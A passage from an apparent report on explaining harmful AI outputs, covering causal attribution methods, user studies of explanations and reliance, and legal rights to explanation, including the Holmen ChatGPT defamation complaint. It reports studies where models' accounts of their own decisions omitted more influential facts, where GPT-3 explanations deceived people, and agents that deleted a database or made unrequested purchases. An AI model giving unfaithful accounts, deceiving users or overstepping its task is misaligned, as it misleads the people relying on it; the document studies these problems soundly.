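*Cited but Unused* (2026) suggests that such repetition also explains its weak results from deleting passages to find where a model's claim came from.

It isn't clear how often harmful outputs have several independent causes. In *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which simulates financial agents, 5.6% of the episodes with losses from infrastructure faults had more than one sufficient cause, but the agents followed fixed procedures and didn't use a language model. Yuan and colleagues found repeated facts in about a fifth of the questions in their main sample, and in more than half of the questions about financial reports. Multiple independent causes are probably more common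 where the same instruction or claim appears in several places, as it often does in company documents.

Claude Code's decline in quality in spring 2026 is a real case with several causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes it to three unrelated changes that affected different users at different times. Two of them overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. During that period, a user who raised the reasoning setting could still encounter the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and might have wrongly concluded that the setting had nothing to do with the problem.

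### Testing a model's reasons for its own decisions

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a chatbot user's situation by testing models' explanations of their own decisions. Eight models read invented client profiles containing 18 facts, recommended a financial adviser for each client, and named three facts as the most influential. The researchers then changed one fact at a time and counted how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of cases, at least one fact the model hadn't named had a larger effect than the weakest of the three it had named.

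Some of those cases are probably due to luck. Each score comes from at most three trials, and comparing the best of 15 unnamed facts with the worst of three named ones makes it easy for an unnamed fact to come out ahead by chance. The test can also miss independent causes. If two facts would each have led to the same recommendation, changing either one alone has no effect, and both score zero. Pawar and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they kept one fact, hid the other 17 and checked whether the recommendation stayed the same. An independent cause should score highly on that test, but the named facts did no better. An unnamed fact scored higher than the weakest named one in 58.1% of cases.

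When an agent fails, the causes may be steps in a long run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that has the agent redo a step, continues the run from there many times, and measures how often it still ends badly. When a failure requires two bad steps, testing each separately can make both look fully responsible or both look irrelevant, depending on what happens to the other step. Shah therefore uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example with a known answer, this method correctly gave the two steps nearly equal shares of responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45.

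Equal shares divide responsibility fairly but don't show what to fix. In the simplest case, two steps each get a share of one half whether the failure needed both steps or could have been caused by either one alone. Correcting one step prevents the failure only if it needed both. Someone repairing the agent therefore also needs the results of particular combinations of changes.

### Testing the change itself

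The most direct way to avoid the housing mistake is to make the proposed change and see what happens, as prompt-counterfactual explanations do. If either of two sentences is enough to cause the harm, masking only one won't prevent it, so the search goes on to pairs. In Goethals and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the explanations averaged just over two sentences. But the quality of the search depends on its sampling, and the researchers stopped each search after 60 seconds, which may be too soon to find a large combination.

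Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue for the same standard with agents in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. A researcher who claims something in an agent's history caused it to fail should restore a saved state from mid-run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue.

A saved state can be restored incorrectly, and comparing the restored copies only with each other can miss the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. They used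 a fixed procedure in place of a language model, and the differences never changed the final score, so the practical effect is unknown.

An agent's mistake may also have changed its environment. If an agent deleted some files and an investigator edits the deletion out of its history without restoring them, the result is a situation that never occurred. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to go back to a point before it happened.

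### When nothing the person can change would help

Some people can't change anything that would reverse a refusal. An applicant for food assistance can't change her age, and nobody can undo a conviction that permanently bars them from public housing. Among the study's refusals with several reasons, no realistic change could reverse 45% for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. These figures count every possible combination of facts once, so they aren't rates among real applicants. Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models' responses made it clear when no change would help.

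Using real credit data, Cheon and colleagues found that in one model, 41.0% of the people refused credit could have reversed the decision by changing one fact, 36.8% would have had to change two or more at once, and 22.2% could do nothing to reverse it. Across nine combinations of data and model, the share who could do nothing ranged from 0.2% to 53.1%. SHAP, a standard method that scores how much each fact contributed to a result, still produced a list of four facts for everyone. In the first model, 77.3% of these lists contained no fact that would have reversed the decision if changed alone.

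Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding such explanations from people who have no recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead. A list of facts can indeed lead people to make pointless changes, but withholding it would also keep them from discovering a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. A family with no recourse could still contest a refusal if the agency had wrongly recorded them as homeowners, but they would need to know the reason for the refusal. It would be better to give the reasons and state plainly that changing the facts behind them won't help or is impossible. If a bar is temporary, as the three-year housing ban after some drug-related evictions is, the explanation should include its end date.

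A company has to check before telling someone that nothing they could change would get them approved. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) describes a method that lists the combinations of facts a person could make true of themselves and runs the model on each. If the list is complete and no combination leads to approval, the person has no recourse. If the list is incomplete, a single approval still proves that recourse exists, but without one the method gives no verdict.

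A chatbot company can't test every possible prompt, so it can't prove that no wording would have avoided a bad reply, but it can report what it tried. A shop whose chatbot gave a customer the wrong return deadline might write: "We asked your question in 40 different ways, and the chatbot nearly always gave the wrong deadline. The error is in our returns page and the chatbot's instructions, and we have to correct both. You don't need to reword your question. Please check the deadline on your receipt, and reply to this message if you have already sent the coat back late."

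A woman who finds a sexualised fake picture of herself has no prompt to reword. She needs to know who can take the picture down, what she has to send them, and whether the company has stopped the system from making more.

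## How people read and use explanations

Even a true and complete explanation can fail because of how people use it. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving people AI answers, some of them wrong, and measuring whether an explanation helps them reject the wrong ones. In the earlier experiments, the explanation gives reasons why the answer is right, as an ordinary chatbot reply does. These reasons may not reflect how the AI produced the answer, but they are the kind of explanation users see most often.

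### Reasons for a wrong answer

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether each of 20 claims was true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection written to fool people. There were five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, the third saw an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

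People judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, compared with 73% using the passages and 59% with no help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and on those claims, people did worse with its explanation than with no help.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 US adults. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources. The table gives the share of correct decisions in both experiments.

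| | No explanation or sources | Explanation | Sources | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues, AI right | 61% | 87% | 79% | 87% |
| Si and colleagues, AI wrong | 49% | 35% | 54% | 43% |
| Kim and colleagues, AI right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Kim and colleagues, AI wrong | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |

The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Participants always saw at least Theta's answer, whereas the first and third groups in the table's upper rows never saw ChatGPT's verdict. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly, which partly explains the very low scores when Theta was wrong.

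Still, sources helped people reject wrong answers in both experiments, and adding an explanation removed much or all of that benefit. In the Theta experiment, the drop from 32% to 23% is about 2.4 times its standard error if we treat the groups as independent. The drop from 54% to 43% in the earlier experiment is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is much weaker evidence on its own. The harm from adding an explanation to a wrong answer without sources is also less certain in the Theta experiment, at about 1.4 standard errors.

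Based on the figures from Si and colleagues, once a model is right more than about 70% of the time, readers make more correct decisions with explanations than with passages, but they still accept more of the model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 950 claims in 1,000 and readers behave as they did in 2023. They would make 844 correct decisions with explanations and 778 with passages, but they would accept about 33 of the 50 errors with explanations and 23 with passages. A company that measures only average accuracy would choose explanations and overlook the additional accepted errors.

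### Contradictions and deception

When people in the ChatGPT experiment correctly rejected an explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (41%). For example, one of Theta's wrong answers stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with Theta's wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers hadn't assigned the inconsistencies at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

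Showing both sides of the argument also raised accuracy from 35% to 56% among people who would otherwise have trusted a wrong explanation. But when ChatGPT's single explanation was right, showing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT could often write a convincing case for the wrong side too.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations chosen to mislead. In the experiment, as described in the 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 1,192 US participants each rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They then saw feedback from an AI system and could change their rating. Half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label such as "This is false",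 while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Neither a high score on a test of careful thinking nor people's level of trust in AI reliably protected them. Explanations were less persuasive when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons, which fits the results for contradictions. Readers can check the logic using only the text, but they need outside knowledge to reject a false reason that would support the conclusion if it were true.

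The researchers had selected the best explanations from several attempts, so the experiment better shows what a deliberate deceiver could achieve than what an ordinary chatbot error does. One of the preprint's examples is also mislabelled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is "painted bright orange" as deceptive, but real flight recorders are orange. If the trivia set contained other mistakes like this, some participants counted as deceived had learned something true, though this would not affect the results for headlines.

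### When the reader is a professional

One might expect trained staff to catch errors before they reach the public. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion for every question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy in advance at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%.

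The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate averaged 76%, and those whose chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate averaged 57%. On 35 questions that had appeared with a wrong suggestion at least once, caseworkers answered 38% correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 19% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, which 75% of the control group got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though there were only four such questions.

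The caseworkers could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and this didn't vary noticeably with the chatbot's accuracy. They also rejected many correct suggestions. Even with a perfectly accurate chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

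This experiment tested suggestions, not explanations, and the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. At work, caseworkers could consult a policy manual if they had time and thought they needed to. Gosciak and colleagues propose adding word-for-word quotations from the policy so that caseworkers can check an answer, but they haven't yet reported whether this improves accuracy.

General trust in a chatbot helps users only when the chatbot is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. Greater trust was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot's first answer was correct and lower accuracy when it was wrong. Greater self-rated familiarity was also associated with lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, so people who feel well informed may not be safer.

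### Putting the evidence on the same screen

Sources can help only if people read them. When Theta's users had links, they opened one in 22% to 28% of cases. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), one click revealed the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

Participants had up to five minutes for each of eight claims. The AI gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and one of three explanations: reasons for the verdict, reasons for its level of certainty, or just a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly affect this choice.

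Participants who got a real explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. In the two groups that got one, 55% and 57% opened everything, compared with 83% of those who got none. Some of those who skipped evidence may have learned enough from the explanation, but they would have been less likely to notice if it had left out a document that contradicted it. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. Anyone writing a misleading explanation could exploit this.

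A low certainty percentage made people more cautious. They used the verdict 47% of the time when certainty was below 50%, and 63% when it was above. This caution couldn't have helped them in this experiment, because its design paired high certainty with right and wrong verdicts equally often. In real use, a percentage helps only if the system is wrong more often when it reports less certainty. The written explanations of uncertainty did no better than the plain number, and some readers found them contradictory.

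"Do more research" was always a safe choice here, so the results don't show how many people would have gone on to find the right answer. Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers, included the experiment as the user study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Despite the thesis's title, the experiment measured what people relied on and how useful they found it, not whether they understood the AI.

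### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested how well people understood three standard kinds of explanation for a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One listed how much each fact had raised or lowered the score, one was a counterfactual explanation, and one was a set of curves showing how the score would change as a single fact varied. In interviews, nine people without training in machine learning saw each explanation separately and answered the same four questions about it. No single explanation was enough to answer all four.

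The participants mostly understood what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and assumed one. Seven of the nine thought that the facts in the smallest change that would have altered the outcome must have been the most important ones in the original decision. Four thought a fact's negative contribution showed which way to change that fact, but the explanation didn't include that information.

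More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When participants saw all three explanations together, they tended to keep using their favourite and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never explained why people's first inference was wrong.

The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who first practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

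| | Explanation only | Chatbot that states the limits | Chatbot that states the limits and adds another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution of each fact | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Curves | 16% | 34% | 61% |

The full version of the chatbot, which kept pointing out limits, also improved people's answers to answerable questions, by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation. A greater readiness to choose "cannot tell" might therefore explain some of the overall gain, but not all of it. Some may also come from extra practice, because these people spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot. Even with this help, people misread the explanation on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

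The study concerned credit scores, but people could easily misread explanations of generated output in the same way. A user who learns that masking "Under" stopped the toxic continuations of the Breitbart sentence may conclude that "Under" is a dangerous word, or that removing it will make other prompts safe. The explanation supports neither conclusion. A developer could add: "This result applies only to this sentence. We tested the word in other sentences and it made no difference." The developer should include the second sentence only if someone has run the test.

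### Teaching people to check instead

Barman, Wood and Pawlowski (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024) argued that users need guidance on which tasks to give a model, how to prompt it and how to verify its output more than they need accounts of how it works. Much of the evidence above supports this. Sources helped people reject wrong answers when explanations didn't, and a person can check a deadline against a receipt without knowing anything about neural networks.

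Many people already accept that they should check AI output for mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy per cent thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. They checked because they had seen errors before, the task was important, or sharing a mistake would embarrass them. Common reasons for not checking were using AI only for unimportant things, trusting it, and thinking that checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time.

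The survey also asked people to highlight the parts of sample notices they found helpful or unhelpful. They responded better to instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy" than to reminders that AI can make mistakes, and some wanted to know exactly how to check. They also liked being told that AI is constantly improving, though this doesn't help anyone catch an error. Nobody measured whether the preferred notices led to more or better checking. People may also describe their own habits too favorably, given how seldom Theta's users opened the links.

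Of those who answered about checking, 11% mentioned checking when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking for that reason catches careless errors but misses plausible ones, and agents' more serious failures may be especially hard to notice. People also need to know where to check. Allan Brooks, for example, mostly asked ChatGPT itself.

Verification can't help once the harm has happened, though. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and the one that bought the journalist's eggs gave nobody an output to check beforehand. Afterwards, the people affected needed an account of what had happened.

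Some people have no chance to check an AI's output. A family asking a caseworker about SNAP may not know that a chatbot suggested the answer. They rely on someone else to check it, and when that person doesn't, they need an explanation from the company or organisation responsible.

Guidance is therefore more useful than an explanation at first, if the user has an answer on screen, time to check it and a source to check it against. It is a poor substitute for an explanation after harm has occurred, and companies can use it to make users responsible for faults that only the companies can fix.

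### What form an explanation should take

The best evidence is about sources. An explanation should show the supporting passage next to the claim, because people often ignore links but will open evidence in the same window. It should also name the source and date, so that readers don't have to guess the source's reliability from the style. The passage has to be real and relevant, as Theta's sources were, and a bad source could easily have made the results worse.

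None of these experiments varied length alone. Short explanations save time, but in the ChatGPT experiment people also saved time when the explanations misled them. A sensible compromise is a short answer with the evidence underneath, as long as the short answer includes every cause the person would have to fix. Splitting a long explanation into parts won't help if readers stop at the part they agree with, as some interview participants did.

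The experiments didn't compare different timings either. The Navigator gave its corrections when a person asked a question that the explanation couldn't answer, which seems better than giving a general list of limits at the start. For an agent, the natural time is before it takes an action that can't be undone.

An explanation should describe uncertainty specifically enough for the reader to act on it. "We are 60% sure" is useful only if the company has checked that such estimates are right about 60% of the time. If it hasn't, it is better to name what is unknown, such as whether the error came from a retrieved page or from the model. The next step the explanation suggests should address that unknown and be something the reader can do.

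For the customer with the coat, the shop's chatbot could show the sentence containing "sixty days" beside its answer, and the date of the page it came from. Underneath, it could add, "This page is from last year. Your receipt shows the deadline for your coat." She could then find the mistake in a few seconds, before it cost her anything.

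## Moral and legal claims to an explanation

A right to an explanation matters when a company would rather not give one. A shop loses little by telling customers that its returns page was out of date, but a company whose chatbot has seriously hurt someone may prefer to give no explanation at all.

### Speaking and acting for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests. One of her examples is a scoring system that Washington, D.C., used to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why.

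She calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy. It consists of people's abilities to have a say in the rules that govern them, to plan their behaviour to meet those rules, and to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't avoid and that hold power over them, such as welfare agencies and lenders.

An important interest isn't enough to establish a right. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh also requires that the right protect the interest better than the alternatives would, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

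One alternative to an explanation is to give people only evidence of unfair treatment. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they need to know why an employer considers a feature relevant before they can object to its use.

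The harder problem is the cost of giving people explanations they can use. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this but would be very expensive. Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people the general rules, the reasons for them, information about what usually helps people meet them, and free expert help in using this information. Her example is Australian welfare software that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without learning how the software had handled their own files.

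### Whether the argument covers chatbots

Vredenburgh's argument is about institutions that make decisions about people. It doesn't fit Allan Brooks's claim to an explanation well, because he could have stopped using ChatGPT at any time. It would fit better if an employer or a public agency had made him use ChatGPT. Third parties have a stronger claim than Brooks in one respect. A woman in a fake picture, for example, never chose to deal with the image generator.

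She also thinks explaining an algorithm takes little effort, but this is more plausible for a scoring system than for a language model. Finding the responsible words in one 17-word prompt took 1,800 runs, and only the developer can look for causes in a closed model's weights. A general account takes much less work per person, because one good post-mortem serves everyone the fault affected. However, someone who reads that a model was too agreeable in April still doesn't know whether that explains the reply she received, whereas a welfare claimant who knows the income rule can apply it to her own case. So after serious harm, a developer should also investigate the individual case.

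### Objections to the right

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan has to request the explanation, understand it and fight the decision, usually without the time or expertise to do so. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that few people can use takes the place of real protection. They saw more promise in other parts of data protection law, such as the right to have data erased and the duty to assess risks before using a system.

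Free experts would reduce this burden. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation is of little use without a way to appeal, and she treats the right to an explanation as one of several rights that have to work together. She also accepts that reform sometimes does more good than explanation, for example when there are too few ways to get something people need. This is a good reply to the claim that explanations are pointless, but Edwards and Veale's objection still stands if nobody pays for the experts.

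Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that no such right exists for most kinds of explanation in most cases. According to a summary by MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Harmful outputs give this view some support. The woman in the fake picture would still need the company to take it down even if she knew exactly how the generator had made it.

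But she also needs to know whether the company has stopped the system from making more, and that requires someone, not necessarily her, to find the cause. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary. If this applies to AI companies, they may owe the public or a regulator an explanation even when they owe none to a particular user. That seems right for faults that affect thousands of people, but it doesn't help someone deciding what to do about her own case.

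### Three cases for testing the law

The law mostly grants explanations to people about whom somebody has made a decision. Three cases show how far that reaches:

- A chatbot advises a user to stop taking a medicine, and he becomes ill.
- A chatbot describes a man as a murderer when somebody asks who he is.
- A lender has a language model read a loan application and write an assessment of the applicant. A clerk reads the assessment and turns her down.

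### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought the regulation offered little support for a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave that right much firmer support in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

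A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal and made the explanation implausible.

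An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The agency supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to list other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

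The Vienna court had asked the EU court for guidance, and in February 2025 the EU court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't readily understand them. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

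The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If a lender asked its language model to justify an assessment, it would get the model's own account, and in Pawar and colleagues' tests such accounts often left out facts that had more influence than the ones they included. The lender would get better evidence by rerunning the assessment with changed facts. It would also have to change facts in combination, or it might give only one of several reasons for the refusal.

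Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret. A company therefore can't avoid the duty just by calling its method secret, although the person may never see the evidence. The person may also have to wait years, as the EU ruling came more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and the dispute then went back to the Vienna court.

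The medicine case falls outside this right because nobody made a decision about the user. He can still ask for a copy of his personal data, which would normally include his conversations. It would probably also include any safety warnings the company had stored about them, since the court noted that the GDPR also covers personal data a company generates itself. A European user in Brooks's position could use such a record to check whether the company's classifiers had flagged the problem at the time.

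The loan refusal is closer, but if the clerk makes a real judgement of his own, software hasn't made the decision alone. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the EU court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same reasoning, the right might still apply if the clerk nearly always follows the generated assessment. But SCHUFA concerned a probability, and a court would have to extend the ruling to a written assessment.

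### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* contains a separate right to an explanation, which doesn't require that software make the decision alone. It has these conditions:

1. A deployer has made a decision about the person. Someone using AI in private life doesn't count as a deployer.
2. The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system.
3. The system appears in Annex III, a list of uses that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 excludes it.
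4. The decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly.
5. The person considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
6. No exception in EU or national law applies, and no other EU law already grants the same right.

The deployer then has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It is reasonable to ask this of a lender that rents its model, because the lender can describe its own procedure without seeing the weights. But the lender could meet the duty without finding out why the model wrote what it did. It might be enough to tell an applicant, "An AI system assessed your papers, and we relied mainly on its finding that your income was unstable," even if that finding was wrong.

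The loan applicant would meet the conditions if the system counts as high-risk. A tenant turned down by a private landlord based on a generated profile probably wouldn't, because Annex III doesn't list private renting. The medicine case and the false murder accusation don't meet the first condition. If an employer relied on the accusation to reject the man, he might have a claim against the employer, but only if the chatbot counted as a high-risk hiring system.

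The start date of Article 86 is also less clear than it looks. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), a package of amendments adopted that summer, left this date unchanged. The package postponed only those rules on high-risk systems that are in three sections of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it formally took effect in August.

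But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, and it now applies to these systems from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86.

Another provision seems to give the lender the better argument. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, the act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs a system in 2026 and keeps its design unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Applicants would do better to rely on the GDPR where they can.

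### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, states as a principle that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The act defines affected people as those whose lives, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects.

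This wording suits generative AI better than the European rights do, because a piece of advice or a false biography is a "result" even when nobody has made a decision. But it is a principle, so it doesn't set out a procedure for demanding an explanation or a penalty for refusing one.

The act's narrower, specific duty requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, to have a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. This duty too applies only as far as is technically feasible, which gives companies more leeway than the EU court allowed. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea's separate personal information law lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision.

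| | Harmful advice | False statement | Loan refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, automated decisions | No | No, unless somebody draws strongly on it | Yes if fully automated, perhaps if the clerk nearly always agrees |
| GDPR, other rights over personal data | A copy of the user's data | Access, correction and erasure, if the statement is personal data | A copy of the assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No, unless a deployer bases a listed decision on it | Yes, but probably not before December 2027 |
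| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In principle, but probably no specific duty | In principle, but probably no specific duty | Yes, as far as technically feasible |

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

The murder accusation comes from a real case. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" among other prompts in August 2024. ChatGPT replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had been convicted of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and sentenced to 21 years in prison.

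None of this happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons. The complaint by the privacy organisation noyb (2025) calls the age gap between the boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. Holmen feared that people in his town might see the reply. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he said in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

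Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet. The GDPR allows non-profits to represent people in this way, so noyb served as the kind of free expert Vredenburgh has in mind. Since ChatGPT had made no decision about Holmen, the complaint relied instead on the part of the GDPR that requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors.

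It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on OpenAI's use of his data and suggested a fine, but it did not ask why ChatGPT had produced the story.

An answer to that question would have helped him judge whether deletion was likely to work. The details could have come from text about him in the training data, from something he had typed earlier, if ChatGPT had access to it, or from coincidence. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so an invented Norwegian story could easily be set there, though the three sons make coincidence less likely. OpenAI could have given the same version of the model his prompt many times in new conversations, then repeated the test with invented Norwegian names. If Trondheim and three sons appeared mostly with Holmen's name, the model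 had probably learned something about him. If they appeared only in his original conversation, his other prompts would be the more likely source.

By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. According to an AFP report in Dawn (2025), noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. Holmen would need evidence from inside the model to settle this, because a correct answer assembled from web pages doesn't show what the model would write without them.

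The complaint also argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. That argument seems to have failed, since noyb's case page shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. The page lists no later developments and still showed the case as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after the complaint. Holmen has not received a ruling or, as far as the public record shows, an explanation.

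The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented statement is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a good case by that test, since the reply gave his full name and read like a news summary. A decision in his favour could still be overturned in court. On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026).

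### Suing in Europe

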